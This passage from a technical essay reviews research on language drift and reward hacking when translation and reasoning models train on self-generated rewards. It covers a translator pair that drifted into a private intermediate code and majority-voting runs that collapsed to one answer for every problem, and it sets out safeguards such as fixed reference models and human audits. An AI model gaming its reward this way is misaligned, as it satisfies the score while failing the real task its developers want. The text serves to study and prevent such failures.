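Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, observed two translation models developing a private code. They linked a French–English model to an English–German one and trained the pair to translate French image captions into German. The first model earned a reward when the second assigned a high probability to the human German translation, and the second was trained on that same translation. The reward didn't require the intermediate text to remain English, just as a round-trip reward doesn't require the German to remain German.

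They then tried adding two terms to the reward. One was the probability of the English under a language model, and the other measured how well the English matched the captioned picture. These are the BLEU scores:

| Training | French to English | French to German via English |
|---|---|---|
| None on the captions | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English–German model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
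| Both, with pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a language model trained on Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with that language model and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Both, with a language model trained on captions, and pictures | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Without the extra terms, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several times. From this, the second model still produced a German sentence about an older man in black looking at the table. One trained model wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

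Most of the recovery came from the language model, although Lee and colleagues emphasise the value of the pictures. The language model recovered 9 of the 15 lost points when trained on Wikipedia and almost 13 when trained on captions, and adding pictures recovered another one or two. With the language model alone, the English also filled up with quotation marks, which are common in ordinary text but rare in captions. These networks were tiny by today's standards, and a modern model starts with much better English.

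*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) uses the same French–English–German game and reports a method that preserved the English model's language score while the German improved. Language drift has since reappeared in large models. According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), leading models increasingly write their step-by-step reasoning in non-standard, ungrammatical and sometimes illegible language. Their training rewards the final answer but does not score the reasoning before it.

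### Majority voting over a long run

The most detailed evidence on long training comes from majority voting. The model answers a problem many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Unlike a round trip, majority voting doesn't map the answers back to the problem.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, using 32 answers to each of 16 problems per step. Accuracy on unseen contest problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of three training sets that peak matched the accuracy reached by training on correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy from training on correct answers kept improving.

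After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This maximises the reward, because identical answers always agree with the majority. The majority answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the update rule from the "eventuell" example multiplies the majority answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ in each full round. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40 per cent reaches 64, 83 and 93 per cent in three rounds, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that the most likely answer's probability tends to 1.

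*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. The researchers tuned five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Nearly all settings eventually failed, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, while rewarding low uncertainty at each word led to repetition. With majority voting, the decline was more gradual.

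Stability also depended on the amount of data and the starting model. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. One small Qwen model's rewards had almost stopped matching the correct ones by step 200, while a related model with more training on worked solutions kept over 80 per cent of its rewards accurate.

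Some warning signs can be detected without correct answers. In the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, the self-assigned reward and the distance from the starting model both jumped just as accuracy began to fall. A reward that reaches its ceiling quickly is also suspicious. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained models on eight problems with correct labels. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps to reach 99 per cent of its highest reward and gained 29.7 points on a standard test, while a Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. The models' uncertainty about the next word is harder to interpret, because it fell during training in one study and was very high after the collapse in the other.

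### What carries over to round trips

Round-trip scoring gives a low score to a model that produces the same output for every input. If a model translated every English sentence as "Guten Morgen", the backward model could not recover the originals. The template answer that ended the majority-voting runs would therefore score badly here, but a private code can score well because it gives different inputs different outputs.

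He et al. class DuPO's reconstruction reward as "external" because the original text comes from real data rather than the model's own judgment, and they expect external rewards to keep working for longer. When one network translates in both directions, the reward is only partly external, because the English original stays fixed but how the model translates the German back changes with training.

More generally, a changing scorer makes reward hacking more likely. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on majority answers collected once, from the model before this training. This was much more stable and performed about as well, which supports collecting preference pairs only once. The starting model probably matters for round-trip training too, so the method is likely to work less well for languages the model barely knows.

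A second view of the same input may also help. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes three Qwen models whose majority votes became much less accurate during training, while a variant that also used rephrased questions stayed stable. For translation, a separately trained backward model might provide this second view.

### Repeated training that stayed stable

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Preference Data*, repeat DPO on translations that the model itself has corrected. Their method, SSPO, doesn't translate anything back. Each round works as follows:

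1. The translator translates new text from several subject areas.
2. An error detector marks each mistake, explains it and suggests a fix.
3. The detector rewrites the translation using its own notes. If it found no mistakes, it skips the sentence.
4. DPO trains the translator with the corrected version as chosen and the first attempt as rejected. An added loss term directly raises the probability of the chosen text.
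5. The detector trains on its own notes, including examples with no errors, so that it doesn't become too critical.

The translator and the detector start as the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and then train separately. Over two rounds, the CometKiwi score for Chinese to English rose from 79.42 to 80.38 and then 80.67, so the second gain was less than a third of the first. Sun and colleagues think the detector had not kept up with the translator. On human-annotated translations, the share of the detector's reported errors that were real rose from 34 to 51 per cent in the first round but only to 52 per cent in the second.

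Repeating the training brought no benefit. The model scored 80.38 when it trained on all 12,800 preference pairs in one round, and 79.77 when the same number was spread over four rounds. The method also depends on a first model trained on about 56,500 translations in which people had marked the errors, with explanations and corrections from GPT-4o. No human evaluated the results, and two rounds are too few to show whether the model would eventually collapse.

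The runs differ a great deal in length and safeguards:

| Run | Feedback | Length | Outcome | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | Majority vote | Peak at 400–600 steps | Collapse | Weak penalty for moving (0.001) |
| He and colleagues, most stable settings | Majority vote | About 1,000 steps | Collapse | Settings tuned for stability |
| Attia and Fikri | Round trip, chrF++ | About 8,000 steps | Still stable | Stronger penalty (0.04), with a moving reference |
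| She and colleagues, mathematics | Hidden number | 600 steps | Level with correct answers | Filtered questions |
| Sun and colleagues | Own corrections | Two rounds | Shrinking gains | New text, separate detector, added loss term |

The chrF++ runs look longer than they were when compared by steps, because each step used only two sentences. Their 8,000 steps covered about 16,000 inputs, counting repeats. Majority voting on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 inputs in one study and lasted for nearly 70,000 in the other. The round-trip runs went past the point where the decline began in the first study, but they were much too short to rule out a later decline.

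### Keeping repeated training under control

The penalty for moving away from the starting model works best if it is always measured from that model. In the "eventuell" example, each round measured the penalty from the previous round's model, so the total movement had no limit. With a reference fixed at the start, the wrong word could never exceed 75 per cent of translations, even if the backward model learned to return "eventually" every time. Freezing the backward model as well would hold the wrong word's share at 29 per cent. Attia and Fikri use moving references, as do Sun and colleagues, which allows more improvement but also more drift. A strong fixed penalty limits drift but also holds back good changes.

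Freezing the backward model prevents the two models from jointly changing what words mean, and training only one model can still preserve most of the improvement. When Lee and colleagues trained only the English–German model, they kept about three quarters of the improvement in German, and the intermediate English did not drift. However, they froze the model that writes the intermediate text, whereas a round-trip developer would freeze the model that reads it.

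The evidence on fresh source text is mixed. New sentences give the model new mistakes to correct, and Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when a model revisits the same prompts. But in majority voting, training was stable on small, repeated sets of problems. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that a constant supply of new problems pushes the model towards one answer that works for all of them. They delayed the collapse by training on the easiest third of DAPO, which they could identify without correct answers by picking problems where a large majority of the model's answers agreed. This suggests training translation models on new text that is within their ability, though nobody has tested this with round trips.

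Early stopping only works if the developer tracks the right measure. Lee and colleagues stopped training according to the German score, which kept improving while the English got worse. A round-trip score can likewise improve while the forward translations get worse. The held-out test should therefore compare the forward translations with human ones, which is how Attia and Fikri could see that their BLEURT run was failing. The test needn't be large. In the majority-voting runs, 1 per cent of DAPO, or about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to find a stopping point close to the best on every other test.

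A small human audit can find faults that a metric misses, if they are common enough. If 5 per cent of translations contain a fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Checking that many would take a little over six hours at the pace of the professional translators who checked English–Russian segments. A fault in 1 per cent of translations needs a sample of about 300, and a single word with a changed meaning is usually rarer still. A better way to find such words is to translate the same text with the starting model and the current one, then list the words whose frequency has changed most, where "punk" would probably have stood out. A bilingual reader can then check sentences that contain the listed words.
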